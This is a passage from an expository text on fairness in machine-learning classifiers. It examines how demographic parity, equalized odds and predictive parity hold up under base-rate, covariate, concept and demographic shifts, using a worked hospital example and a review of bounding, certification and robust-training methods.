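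In the hospital both slopes are 0.6, so when group B's base rate rises by 0.2, group A's must rise by 0.2 as well. In a separate remark, Asiaee and Aryan describe the exception as base rates that change by the same ratio, which is too loose. Consider a classifier with these rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
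| Acceptance rate | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Acceptance rate if both base rates grow by half | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Acceptance rate if both base rates rise by 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The slopes are equal, and demographic parity survives only when the absolute changes match.

Asiaee and Aryan prove a similar theorem for predictive parity, which can hold both before and after the shift only if the odds of illness change by the same factor in both groups. This is because the odds of illness among flagged patients equal the whole group's odds multiplied by TPR/FPR, and the shift does not change TPR/FPR. In group B the odds rose from 0.4/0.6 to 0.6/0.4, a factor of 2.25, while in group A they did not change.

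Equal TPR/FPR ratios in the two groups are not enough to preserve predictive parity, although the theorem lists them as an exception. The hospital's classifier had a ratio of 4 in both groups and still lost predictive parity. A classifier with no false positives keeps it, because everyone it flags is ill whatever the base rate.

A hospital that must satisfy demographic parity will therefore usually have to reset its thresholds when base rates change. Asiaee and Aryan's method, TAP-GPPS, resets them without labels from the new population.

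### When the ill no longer have the same kinds of files

Equalized odds survives a rise in illness only if the newly ill have files like those of earlier ill patients. Whether they do depends partly on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies cases in which the label causes the features. Pneumonia causes the signs on a chest X-ray, so the X-rays of pneumonia patients plausibly look the same whether the disease is common or rare. The features cause the label when, for example, a program predicts heart disease from environmental risk factors. If more people in group B encounter those risk factors, more of them will fall ill, and the mix of files will change too.

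Where the label does cause the features, equalized odds can also keep a classifier's average loss stable when the link between the label and sex changes. Makar and D'Amour consider populations in which the overall share of pneumonia patients is fixed but the link between pneumonia and sex varies. They use a stronger version of equalized odds, which requires the scores themselves to have the same distribution in both sexes among patients with the same diagnosis. A classifier that meets it has the same average loss in all these populations. Its loss on men with pneumonia equals its loss on women with pneumonia, and likewise for healthy patients, so the share of men in each group doesn't affect the average. They also prove that the best classifier with this stable loss satisfies equalized odds, and that it violates demographic parity wherever pneumonia rates differ between the sexes.

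One test of this idea used 21,232 chest X-ray studies. In the training data, 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men, so about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. An ordinary neural network learned to use signs of the patient's sex as a shortcut. It performed better than networks trained with a fairness constraint when the test data had the same link between sex and pneumonia, but its performance fell quickly as that link changed. A fairness constraint usually lowers accuracy in the training population, but it can make accuracy steadier across other populations.

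The heart disease case can illustrate covariate shift. Suppose the hospital flags patients in group B who have many risk factors, and the number of such patients grows. The chance of illness for a patient with a given file stays the same, at 320 in 440 with many risk factors and 80 in 560 with few.

| Group B, per 1,000 patients | Ill, before | Not ill, before | Ill, after | Not ill, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
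| Many risk factors (flagged) | 320 | 120 | 432 | 162 |
| Few risk factors (not flagged) | 80 | 480 | 58 | 348 |

In group B, the base rate rises from 0.40 to 0.49. The true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 432/490, or 0.88, because more of the ill now have many risk factors, and the false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 162/510, or 0.32. Group A has not changed, so equalized odds now fails by 0.08 among the ill and by 0.12 among the rest. An observer who saw only the base rate could mistake the change for a base-rate shift and wrongly expect equalized odds to hold. Demographic parity also fails, with an acceptance rate of 0.594 in group B and 0.44 in group A.

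Predictive parity survives in this example only because the patients in all flagged files have the same chance of being ill. Suppose instead that the original 440 flagged files were of two kinds, with 180 ill patients among 200 files of the first kind and 140 among 240 files of the second. If the number of files of the second kind doubles, the share of ill patients among those flagged falls from 320/440, or 0.73, to 460/680, or 0.68.

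*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation of the data can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier trained on it once the distribution of features shifts. This limit also applies to the FARE certificate.

Steady accuracy does not imply fairness either. Singh and colleagues simulated a flu diagnosis program that uses a person's age group, exposure risk and temperature, at sites where the quality of temperature measurement varies. A classifier that ignored temperature kept its accuracy when the sites differed, but it had larger violations of equalized odds between adults and children. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could mistake such a classifier for a safe one.

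### When the same file means something else

In concept shift, the chance of illness changes for patients with a given file. In the original group B, 440 of the 1,000 patients have many risk factors, and 320 of those 440 are ill. A new drug that protects some of them could reduce the number who are ill to 220 without changing anything else.

The classifier receives the same features and flags the same 440 people, so its acceptance rate stays at 0.44 and demographic parity holds. But the true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 220/300, or 0.73, and the false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 220/700, or 0.31. Only half of the flagged patients are ill. If group A does not receive the drug, the other three criteria fail. If both groups receive it and respond alike, the gaps between them stay at zero, but the classifier becomes less accurate in both groups.

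Demographic parity and equalized odds are vulnerable to different changes. If illness becomes more common in one group but the files of ill and healthy patients look the same as before, equalized odds still holds, while that group's acceptance rate can shift and break demographic parity. If the files stay the same but their relation to illness changes, as with the drug, equalized odds can fail even though acceptance rates stay the same. A hospital that tracked only those rates would miss the drug's effect.

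*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* ranks concept shift as the hardest of the shifts that involve features and labels. The training data cannot show how the relation between features and labels will change, and data from the new population gives no information about the change until that data is labeled.

### When the mix of groups changes

Suppose group B grows from half of the hospital's patients to four fifths, and everything within each group stays the same. All four criteria compare rates calculated within each group, so this demographic shift changes none of the gaps.

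Harm can arise when the population's proportions change for an attribute other than the one the fairness criterion uses to define groups. In an experiment by Giguere and colleagues on the Adult data, the criterion compares Black and white people while the proportion of women changes.

Let groups A and B be two races, and suppose the hospital's classifier has these true positive rates:

| | Men | Women | Half are women | Four fifths are women |
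|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Group B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last two columns give the overall rate in each group for different shares of women among its ill patients. When half of the ill patients are women, the hospital's audit by race shows no gap. When four fifths are women, ill patients in group A are 6 percentage points less likely to be flagged than those in group B, although the classifier treats men and women of each race as before. The gap among women already existed, but an opposite gap among men cancelled it when half of the ill patients were women.

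An audit by race and sex together would have found both gaps. If the true positive rate were the same for all four combinations of race and sex, no change in the proportion of women could create a gap between the races. But the hospital has to guess which attribute will shift, and each attribute it adds to the audit splits its data into smaller groups.

### Fairness defined as stability

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a classifier as fair if its predictions change little when the population changes in a specified way, such as in its group proportions. Some choices of which changes to consider and how to measure their effect give familiar fairness criteria.

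For demographic parity, they vary the share of one group and keep everything within the groups fixed. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two acceptance rates and $s$ the share of group B. The overall acceptance rate is

$$r_A + s\,(r_B - r_A).$$

If a classifier accepts 80% of group A and 40% of group B, its overall acceptance rate is 80% when everyone is in group A, 60% when the groups are the same size, and 40% when everyone is in group B. Changing the mix of groups can therefore change the overall rate by at most 40 points, which is the demographic parity gap. The overall rate is the same for every mix if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity.

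This result keeps the overall acceptance rate stable, which matters to an institution with limited capacity. After illness rises in group B, the example hospital flags 44% of group A and 56% of group B. With equal numbers in each group, it flags 500 patients per 1,000. If group B grows to four fifths of the patients, it flags 536 and needs more nurses. This change in proportions does not affect the gap between the groups. The result does not protect the gap against a base-rate shift, which changes $r_B$.

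Taturyan and colleagues treat equal opportunity in the same way, but vary each group's share only among people who are ill. The overall true positive rate then changes by at most the equal opportunity gap. Their definition also covers individual fairness if the change moves each person's features by a small distance.

In one experiment, Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on income data from California and applied them in 11 other states with different proportions of White residents. In states with a high proportion, the classifiers trained with two existing fairness methods, including the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, had overall acceptance rates below the target. The states differ in more than their racial mix, as Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge, so the theory explains only part of this drift. They propose a training procedure that keeps the overall rate near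 a chosen level and limits the gap between groups.

### The criteria and the shifts together

In practice several shifts often occur at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions using cases from two US states and tested it on cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. Statistical tests showed that the two sets of cases differed in the age of the patients, in the frequency of some skin conditions among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same skin condition. The data met none of the requirements for fairness to carry over.

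The table below therefore applies when only one kind of shift occurs. "Holds" means the rates the criterion compares stay the same, so the gap between them does too. "Can fail" means some shifts of that kind change the gap, although changes in the rates may cancel in a particular case.

| Shift | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
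| Demographic shift in the protected groups | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Demographic shift in another attribute | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Covariate shift | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Concept shift, with the mix of features in each group fixed | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

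## How unfair can a classifier become if only the size of the change is known?

A hospital can calculate exactly how a fairness gap will change only if it knows the new base rates or the new mix of files. A hospital about to use its classifier in another town usually knows neither, but it may be willing to assume that the town differs from its training population by no more than a certain amount. Worst-case analysis uses that assumption to limit the gap. The hospital chooses a measure of distance between populations, sets a maximum, and finds the largest gap among all populations within that distance of the training population. If the town is within the maximum distance, its gap cannot be larger than that.

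Chen and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. With $S$ for the training population, $T$ for a possible deployment population, $D$ for the distance and $B$ for its maximum, the worst case is

$$\sup_{T:\ D(T,S)\,\le\, B} \text{gap}(T),$$

where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no gap in the set exceeds. Each group has its own distance and its own maximum, because the hospital may expect one group to change more than another. The theory makes no assumption about why the population changes. It treats the new population as if an adversary had picked it.

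The formula defines the worst case without giving a way to compute it, since the set contains infinitely many populations. One shortcut is to find a limit on how fast the gap can grow. If a change of one unit in group $g$ can never add more than $L_g$ to the gap, then

$$\text{gap after} \le \text{gap before} + \sum_g L_g B_g.$$

A Lipschitz bound limits the gap between the two groups to today's gap plus, for each group, the rate multiplied by the maximum distance. If the gap is 0.02 today and each group has a rate of 0.6 and a maximum distance of 0.05, the gap can reach at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.08.

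### If base rates may move

For a base-rate shift, Chen and colleagues measure distance by the change in each group's base rate. The slope of the acceptance rate, TPR − FPR, serves as the rate $L_g$. For demographic parity with $k$ groups, the bound is

$$\text{gap after} \le \text{gap before} + (k-1)\sum_g B_g\,|\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g|.$$

The factor $k-1$ arises because the gap is a sum over all pairs of groups, and each group belongs to $k-1$ pairs. With two groups, the factor is 1. Chen and colleagues' printed definition appears to count each pair twice, but they count each pair once in their proofs, as in the formula here.

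Suppose group A's base rate is fixed, group B's can change by 0.2, and TPR − FPR is 0.6. The bound adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the gap. The example hospital's gap grew by exactly this much when illness rose in group B, so no smaller bound would be correct.

If group A's base rate may also change by 0.2, the bound adds 0.24. The gap can get that large only if the two base rates move in opposite directions. An epidemic that raises both by 0.2 leaves the hospital's gap at zero, but the bound is still 0.24 because it does not depend on the direction of the changes. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where base rates changed in response to the classifier's decisions. The bound was close when the groups' acceptance rates moved apart and too high when they moved together.

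A more accurate classifier gets a weaker assurance from this theorem, because its acceptance rate follows the base rate more closely:

| Classifier | TPR − FPR | Added to the gap by a base-rate change of 0.2 in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| The hospital's | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.20 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will transfer. The trade-off applies only to demographic parity. The equalized odds gap does not change for any of the three classifiers, so on that measure the table gives the hospital no reason to prefer a less accurate one.

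### If the mix of files may move

For covariate shift, the distance depends on how much more or less common each kind of file becomes. Let the weight of a file be its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one, within the same group. A weight of 1.3 means that such files have become 30% more common. The weights average 1 over the old population, and their variance measures the size of the shift. For two groups with acceptance rates $r_g$ in the training population, Chen and colleagues prove that for demographic parity

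$$\text{gap after} \le \text{gap before} + \sum_g \sqrt{r_g(1-r_g)\cdot \text{Var}(\text{weight}_g)}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between a file's weight and its chance of a flag. If the files that become more common are mostly flagged ones, the rate rises.
2. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations.
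3. The chance of a flag lies between 0 and 1 and averages $r_g$, so its variance is at most $r_g(1-r_g)$.

With an acceptance rate of 0.3 and a weight variance of 0.1 in each group, each term is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.145$, so the bound adds about 0.29. A shift can widen the gap between the groups by this much. If flagged files become 48% more common in group B and the rest become 21% less common, the weight variance is 0.1 and the acceptance rate rises from 0.30 to 0.445. The reverse change in group A lowers its rate to 0.155.

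A shift with the same variance can also leave the acceptance rate unchanged. If half of the flagged files and half of the unflagged ones become 32% more common, and the rest become 32% less common, the variance is again 0.1 but the acceptance rate stays at 0.3. The variance reflects every change in the files, including changes in features that the classifier ignores, so a shift with a large variance may be harmless.

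People's reactions to the classifier can also shift the mix of files. Suppose a lender gives applicants scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and accepts those above 0.5. Rejected applicants within 0.1 of the threshold try to improve their finances, and those closer to it are more likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues model this case and find a weight variance of two thirds of 0.1, or 0.067. Half of those who try succeed, so the acceptance rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, a change of 0.05, which is within the theorem's bound of 0.129. The formula they print for this case omits the theorem's square root and gives a bound of 0.017, which is smaller than the actual change.

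Equal opportunity is harder to bound under covariate shift because the mix of files among the ill depends on both the features and the chance of illness. Chen and colleagues find the range of possible true positive rates for each group, then take the largest difference between the top of one group's range and the bottom of the other's. If the rate can lie between 0.75 and 0.85 in group A and between 0.70 and 0.88 in group B, the worst gap is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. They find the ranges by a geometric argument, which gives no simple formula.

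### The bounds on census data

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in 1,599,229 records from the US Census Bureau, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. Their classifiers used ten features, such as age, occupation and education, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups were men and women, and each had its own threshold.

They first ran a statistical test to see which kind of shift had occurred. Between states, features such as race and working hours differed much more than the share of people with high incomes. Within a state, the share with high incomes changed more than the features did between 2014 and 2018. They therefore used the covariate bound for a classifier moved to another state and the base-rate bound for one used in the same state four years later.

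The base-rate bound was higher than the actual change in the demographic parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate bound for demographic parity was useful only for some thresholds. The bound for equal opportunity overestimated the gap and was closest for accurate classifiers.

Neither kind of shift occurred in pure form, so the theorems did not strictly apply. The results show only that the bounds can be informative when their assumptions roughly hold. The test for choosing between the bounds also used data from both populations, which an institution does not have before it deploys a classifier. Chen and colleagues point out that when a change combines both kinds of shift, the bounds cannot simply be applied one after the other, because that would require knowing the population between the two shifts.

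### A limit on errors instead of the gap

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the classifier's average loss, such as its error rate, in the worst population within a given distance. The bound covers only populations in which all groups have the same base rate. Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold in such populations, so a conflict between these criteria cannot explain a classifier's poor performance there.

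They measure distance with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. To make the problem solvable, they split the population into subgroups by group and label. The hospital would have four: ill and healthy patients in group A, and ill and healthy patients in group B. If only the sizes of the subgroups change, the distance $H$ depends on their shares before and after, $p_i$ and $q_i$:

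$$H^2 = 1-\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

If only the sizes of the subgroups change, the classifier's error rate within each subgroup stays the same, and the worst population is the one that gives the most weight to the subgroups with the most errors. A computer can find this population exactly. If the features within subgroups may change too, the method also needs a limit on how much the error rate within each subgroup can grow. Kang and colleagues use an inexact limit, so the resulting certificate is also inexact. In both versions, the calculation needs only the subgroups' sizes and losses, so it works for any classifier. It can use confidence intervals for these quantities to allow for sampling error.

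Kang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and law school records, with a small neural network as the classifier. For each dataset they generated 30,000 populations with equal base rates and compared the classifier's loss on each with the certified limit. When only subgroup sizes changed, the highest loss came close to the limit. When features changed as well, the gap was larger.

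The table gives certified error rates for the Adult data, with men and women as the groups. The "even" classifier is hypothetical and makes the same share of errors in all four subgroups.

| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only subgroup sizes change, trained classifier | 18.2% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 39.7% |
| Only subgroup sizes change, even classifier | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
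| Features change too, trained classifier | 27.4% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 82.8% |
| Features change too, even classifier | 26.6% | 40.7% | 55.3% | 69.5% | 82.4% |

The classifiers differ clearly in the first two rows. No change in subgroup sizes can hurt the even classifier, but the trained one would do worse if its weak subgroup grew. In the last two rows, where features may change, the difference almost disappears. The certificate there mostly measures how much damage any classifier could suffer at that distance, so the hospital learns little from it about unfairness. At distances of 0.3 or more, the certified error is higher than that of a coin toss.

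If the set includes only populations with equal base rates, it can be empty, and then no certificate exists, even if the deployment population is identical to the training population. Suppose the hospital's groups are equally large, and 40% of group A and 60% of group B are ill. The nearest population with equal base rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.07, so the set is empty for any maximum distance below that. Kang and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that the training population is too unequal.

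A limit on the average error also does not limit the gap between groups, because a small subgroup can have an error rate much higher than the average. Kang and colleagues prove that the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps both stay below $\varepsilon$ if the error rate is below $\varepsilon$ in every subgroup.

### People near the decision boundary

The audits in *From Fragile to Certified* return to the gap itself and measure the change in population with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. Two towns whose patients have slightly different blood pressures are close by this measure even if no reading occurs in both towns, whereas the Hellinger distance between them would then be as large as possible.

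In the simplest version, each person's features may move by at most a distance $\delta$, so only people within $\delta$ of the decision boundary can gain or lose a flag. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of ill patients in group A and 78% in group B. Another 3% of ill patients in group A are unflagged but within $\delta$ of the boundary, and 4% of ill patients in group B are flagged but within $\delta$ of it. In the worst case, the first set gains flags and the second loses them. The rates become 83% and 74%, and the gap grows from 2 to 9 percentage points. The audit also calculates the gap when group B gains flags and group A loses them, and keeps the larger result.

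Another version limits the average movement instead, so some people may move far if others stay put. The computer ranks people by how much changing their decision would widen the gap per unit of movement, then changes decisions in that order until the average movement reaches the limit. The ranking is quick, but finding each person's distance to the boundary is slow.

Small groups are harder to certify. In a simplified condition from the paper, the allowance is the share of the whole population that lies near the boundary, divided by the share that belongs to the smaller set in the comparison. Suppose 1% of all patients are near the boundary. If ill patients in group B make up 20% of all patients, the allowance for equal opportunity is 0.05. If they make up only 2%, the allowance rises to 0.5, which makes the certificate almost useless.

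The audit covers only some distribution shifts. The method does not allow anyone's group or label to change, because it assumes that both are recorded correctly. The paper proves that every population the audit considers therefore has the same joint proportions of group and label as the data. If 20% of the hospital's patients are ill members of group B, so are 20% of the people in each of these populations.

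This excludes base-rate shifts of any size and changes in the groups' proportions. It also excludes the earlier risk-factor and new-drug examples, since both changed the share of ill patients in group B. The set can include a change in the proportion of women within each race, as long as the share of ill patients in each race stays the same. Leaving out pure base-rate shifts does little harm to an audit of equalized odds, but it makes an audit of demographic parity miss the most obvious danger. The audit also doesn't cover wrong labels. If doctors have missed some ill patients, the audit counts those patients as healthy in every population it considers.

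The distance must also cover sampling error, because the audit starts from a sample. The paper's main theorem states that, given enough data, the worst case around the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the gap in the sampled population. The theorem does not extend to a second population some distance from the first. The distance needed for this guarantee shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of records, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records.

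The experiments also concern sampling. On eight datasets, the measured gaps varied widely across 10,000 random samples of 1,000 records, even when the classifier stayed the same. Another test used home equity loan applications. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and computed the worst-case gap for a distance of 0.01. This figure usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. But the samples came from that same dataset, so the test shows protection against an unlucky sample and gives no evidence about a move to a new town.

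### Choosing the distance

All these methods require the hospital to supply the maximum distance, and nobody knows the right value in advance. If it is too small, the real population may lie outside the set, and then the bound does not apply, while a value that is too large gives a bound that holds but is too loose to be useful. For example, with an acceptance rate of 0.3 in both groups, the covariate bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap, at a weight variance of about 1.2.

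The hospital also has to choose which distance to use, and that choice can matter more than its numerical value. If the illness rate in group B rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the groups are equally large, the distance in base rates is 0.2, and the bound is exact. The Hellinger distance is only 0.10, but Kang and colleagues' certificate does not apply because the new base rates are unequal. The distance used in the Wasserstein audit is infinite.

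One reply to this objection is to start from the largest gap the hospital would accept and work out how much change the classifier can tolerate. Suppose the demographic parity gap is zero today and the limit is 0.05. For base-rate shift, the changes in the two groups can then total at most about 8 percentage points, as found earlier. For covariate shift with acceptance rates of 0.3, the weight variance in each group must stay below about 0.003, so the frequency of a typical file can change by only about 5%. Chen and colleagues argue that a fairness guarantee should always come with a bound of this kind, just as a measurement should come with its uncertainty.

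Even when we know how much change a classifier can tolerate, someone must judge whether the real change will stay within that limit. Doctors and public health officials can do this for base rates, because they know roughly how much more common a disease has become in each group over the past decade and whether 8 points is a lot. They have no similar intuition for a weight variance of 0.003 or a Hellinger distance of 0.1, so someone would have to estimate such figures from earlier changes in the hospital's own files. Those estimates would be of little use for a town from which the hospital has no data.

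## Can a classifier be trained to stay fair in a population it has not seen?

A worst-case bound limits how unfair a finished classifier can become. A hospital can also use what it knows about the new town while it trains the classifier or sets the thresholds, so that the gap stays small after the move. One method for doing this needs only a range for the share of women among the new patients, while others need the new patients' files or a diagram of what causes what.

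### If the hospital can give ranges for demographic proportions

A hospital can use Shifty, an algorithm by Giguere and colleagues, if it can name an attribute whose proportions may change, such as sex, and give a range for each proportion. Like other Seldonian algorithms, Shifty chooses a classifier on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, but the test it uses is new.

Return to the audit by race. In group A the classifier flags 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women, and in group B it flags 80% of both. Half of the patients are women, and the hospital expects between 40% and 80% after the move. To keep the arithmetic simple, let illness be equally common in men and women, and let both races have the same share of women. The test then has two steps:

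1. Shifty gives each test file a weight, which is the new share of the patient's sex divided by the old share. If 80% of the new patients are women, a woman's file counts 1.6 times and a man's 0.4 times. The weighted true positive rate in group A is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.74.
2. It computes an upper bound on the gap from the weighted files, and searches the range for the share of women that makes this bound largest. The classifier passes only if the largest bound is within the tolerance.

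The gap is zero when half of the patients are women, 0.02 when 40% are, and 0.06 when 80% are. With a tolerance of 0.05, Shifty rejects the classifier, although an ordinary Seldonian test with enough data would accept it. A classifier that flagged 85% of ill men and 75% of ill women in group A would have a gap of at most 0.03 over the whole range, and could pass if the sampling margin were below 0.02.

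Searching over many possible shares of women does not weaken the guarantee. The new town has only one actual share, and the bound for that share is wrong with probability at most $\delta$. The largest bound in the range is at least as high, so it is also wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

Weighting makes the estimates less precise. As a rough rule, $n$ weighted files give about the same precision as $n/\overline{w^2}$ unweighted files, where $\overline{w^2}$ is the average squared weight. With weights of 1.6 and 0.4, 1,000 files are equivalent to about 735 unweighted ones. If women made up only 10% of the training data and half of the new patients, 1,000 files would be equivalent to about 360.

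Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult data, comparing races while the proportion of women shifted, and allowed a failure rate of 5%. Over 25 trials, Shifty's failure rate after the shift stayed below that limit, while ordinary Seldonian algorithms often returned classifiers that were fair in the training population but unfair after the shift. Twenty-five trials are few for checking a 5% limit, since an algorithm that fails 11% of the time would get through all of them without a failure about one time in twenty. The guarantee is also approximate, because the tested version computes its bounds with Student's t-test.

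Some of the competing methods in this experiment were designed for fairness criteria other than the ones tested, so their failures are weak evidence against them. A failure rate also counts a gap just above the limit the same as a large one. One competitor, RFLearn, failed every time, but its average violation was only 0.0175.

*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) introduces RFLearn, which reweights the training data to resemble the new population and then trains for the worst case among weights near the estimated ones. In the paper's experiments on Adult and the Dutch census, two simplified versions used the weights for accuracy but not in the fairness constraint. On Adult, one of these reached an accuracy of 0.788, against 0.762 for a method without robust training, but both were unfair on the test data. The full versions, which also applied the worst case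 to the fairness constraint, were fair there. If a hospital corrects for a shift only to improve accuracy, its classifier may therefore still be unfair.

It is less certain that Shifty is accurate enough to be useful. According to the reproduction study *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, the original paper claimed that Shifty loses no performance given enough training data. But Taturyan and colleagues found a large loss when they compared Shifty with their own method. Shifty's accuracy stayed close to 0.5 on the COMPAS data, and on Adult it was up to 30 percentage points below that of an unconstrained classifier. At some settings, Shifty found no solution in half of the runs.

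Their tolerances, from 0.005 to 0.15, probably explain part of this. Certifying a very small gap takes a lot of data unless the classifier gives nearly everyone the same decision, in which case both the gap and the sampling margin are close to zero. When the tolerance is tight, a search for classifiers that pass the test therefore tends to find such useless ones.

### If the hospital has the new patients' files but not their diagnoses

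A hospital that already has files from the new town can measure part of the change instead of guessing a range. Asiaee and Aryan's method, TAP-GPPS, does this for base-rate shifts and is designed to achieve demographic parity.

It begins by estimating the new base rates. A base-rate shift leaves each group's true and false positive rates as they were, so the acceptance rate reveals the base rate. In the example hospital, illness rose in group B and the classifier began to flag 56% of the group. The new base rate $\pi$ must satisfy

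$$0.56 = 0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi),$$

which gives $\pi = 0.6$. This technique is called black-box shift estimation. An alternative, expectation–maximisation, starts from the old base rate, corrects every score for it, takes the average corrected score as a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. The two performed almost equally well in the experiments.

TAP-GPPS then corrects the scores. Under a base-rate shift, Bayes' rule implies that each patient's odds of illness change by the same factor as the group's odds. In group B that factor is 2.25, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.69.

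Finally, it resets the thresholds. For each of many possible acceptance rates, it finds the threshold in each group that produces that rate. It keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error, which it can calculate without new diagnoses. Within a group, the error rate is

$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR},$$

and the training data supply TPR and FPR.

On the Adult data, resampled to change the base rates, the method removed most of the gap:

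| Base rates after the shift | Demographic parity gap, old classifier | Gap with TAP-GPPS | Accuracy with TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.850 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.821 |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | 0.806 |

In the first two rows the old classifier was more accurate, by 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Nearly all the improvement comes from resetting the thresholds. In simulated data, the old classifier had a gap of 0.106. TAP-GPPS reduced it to 0.020, and resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores reduced it to 0.023. The correction keeps patients within each group in the same order, so the hospital flags the same 50% of group B with or without it. The correction affects only the choice of the common acceptance rate.

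The hospital can count the flags in the new files, so it can reach demographic parity even if the change is not a base-rate shift. Only the corrected scores and the estimated error depend on the assumption that it is.

Thresholds that enforce demographic parity violate equalized odds, which the shift would have left intact. In the simulation, they raised the combined differences between groups in true and false positive rates from 0.029 to about 0.15.

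Asiaee and Aryan also bound the error in the estimated gap. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of files per group, and is larger when TPR − FPR is small, because the classifier's acceptance rate then changes little with the base rate. The hospital cannot calculate a numerical bound because the constants are unspecified, as in the theorem for the reductions method. In the simulation, about 500 unlabelled files per group brought the gap below 0.05.

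Equal opportunity under covariate shift is harder, because the hospital cannot count flags among the ill without knowing who is ill. The usual remedy is importance weighting. As in the covariate bound, each training file is weighted by how frequent its kind is in the new town divided by how frequent it is in the training data. Shifty uses the same method with only a few weights, one for each demographic category. With many features, some kinds of file will be common in the new town but very rare in the training data, so a few patients can dominate the result.

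In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) consider this weighting too fragile. Suppose a test result follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both towns, but the average in the new town is $d$ standard deviations higher. The average squared weight is then $e^{d^2}$. By the rule used for Shifty, 1,000 training files are equivalent to about 368 if $d = 1$, and about 18 if $d = 2$. Rezaei and colleagues also state that the average weight in the new population is not finite in such a case. This is wrong, because that average is also $e^{d^2}$, but the smaller effective sample is still a practical problem.

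Their method trains the classifier as one player in a game against an adversary. The adversary assigns each new patient a probability of being ill, chosen to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. When applied to the training files, these probabilities must reproduce the observed averages that connect features with illness. The classifier chooses the scores that minimise its loss against this adversary. The method builds on a version without fairness, in which scores move towards 0.5, and so become less confident, for kinds of file that are common in the new town but rare in the training data.

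To promote fairness, the method penalizes differences in true positive rates between groups, using the adversary's probabilities in place of the missing diagnoses. The penalty also requires the share of ill patients in each group of the new population. The method estimates these shares by first running the game without the penalty, so an error in the estimates carries over into the penalty. Demographic parity requires neither the diagnoses nor these shares, and the method can impose it on the new files as an ordinary constraint.

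Rezaei and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness than methods that accounted for the shift alone, fairness alone, or both. But a penalty only discourages a gap, and it doesn't give the hospital an upper bound on the gap that holds with 95% confidence.

### If the hospital knows which features keep their meaning

Singh and colleagues' method requires a causal graph instead of files from the new town. The graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and extra arrows mark the parts of the system that may differ between places.

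In the graph for the flu simulation, age group and exposure each have an arrow to flu, and flu has an arrow to temperature. Extra arrows point to temperature and age group because the quality of temperature readings and the share of children vary between sites. A reading of 38°C therefore does not mean the same thing at every site, but age and exposure have the same relation to flu at all of them.

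The algorithm looks for a set of features that meets two conditions. The chance of illness given those features must be the same in every population, and the features must meet the earlier condition under which the chosen criterion carries over. The algorithm ranks all sets of features by their error in the training data, then uses the graph to check each in turn until it finds one that meets both conditions. It then trains a classifier on that set with an ordinary fairness constraint. If no set meets both conditions, it returns no solution. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so a hospital with many features has to discard some beforehand.

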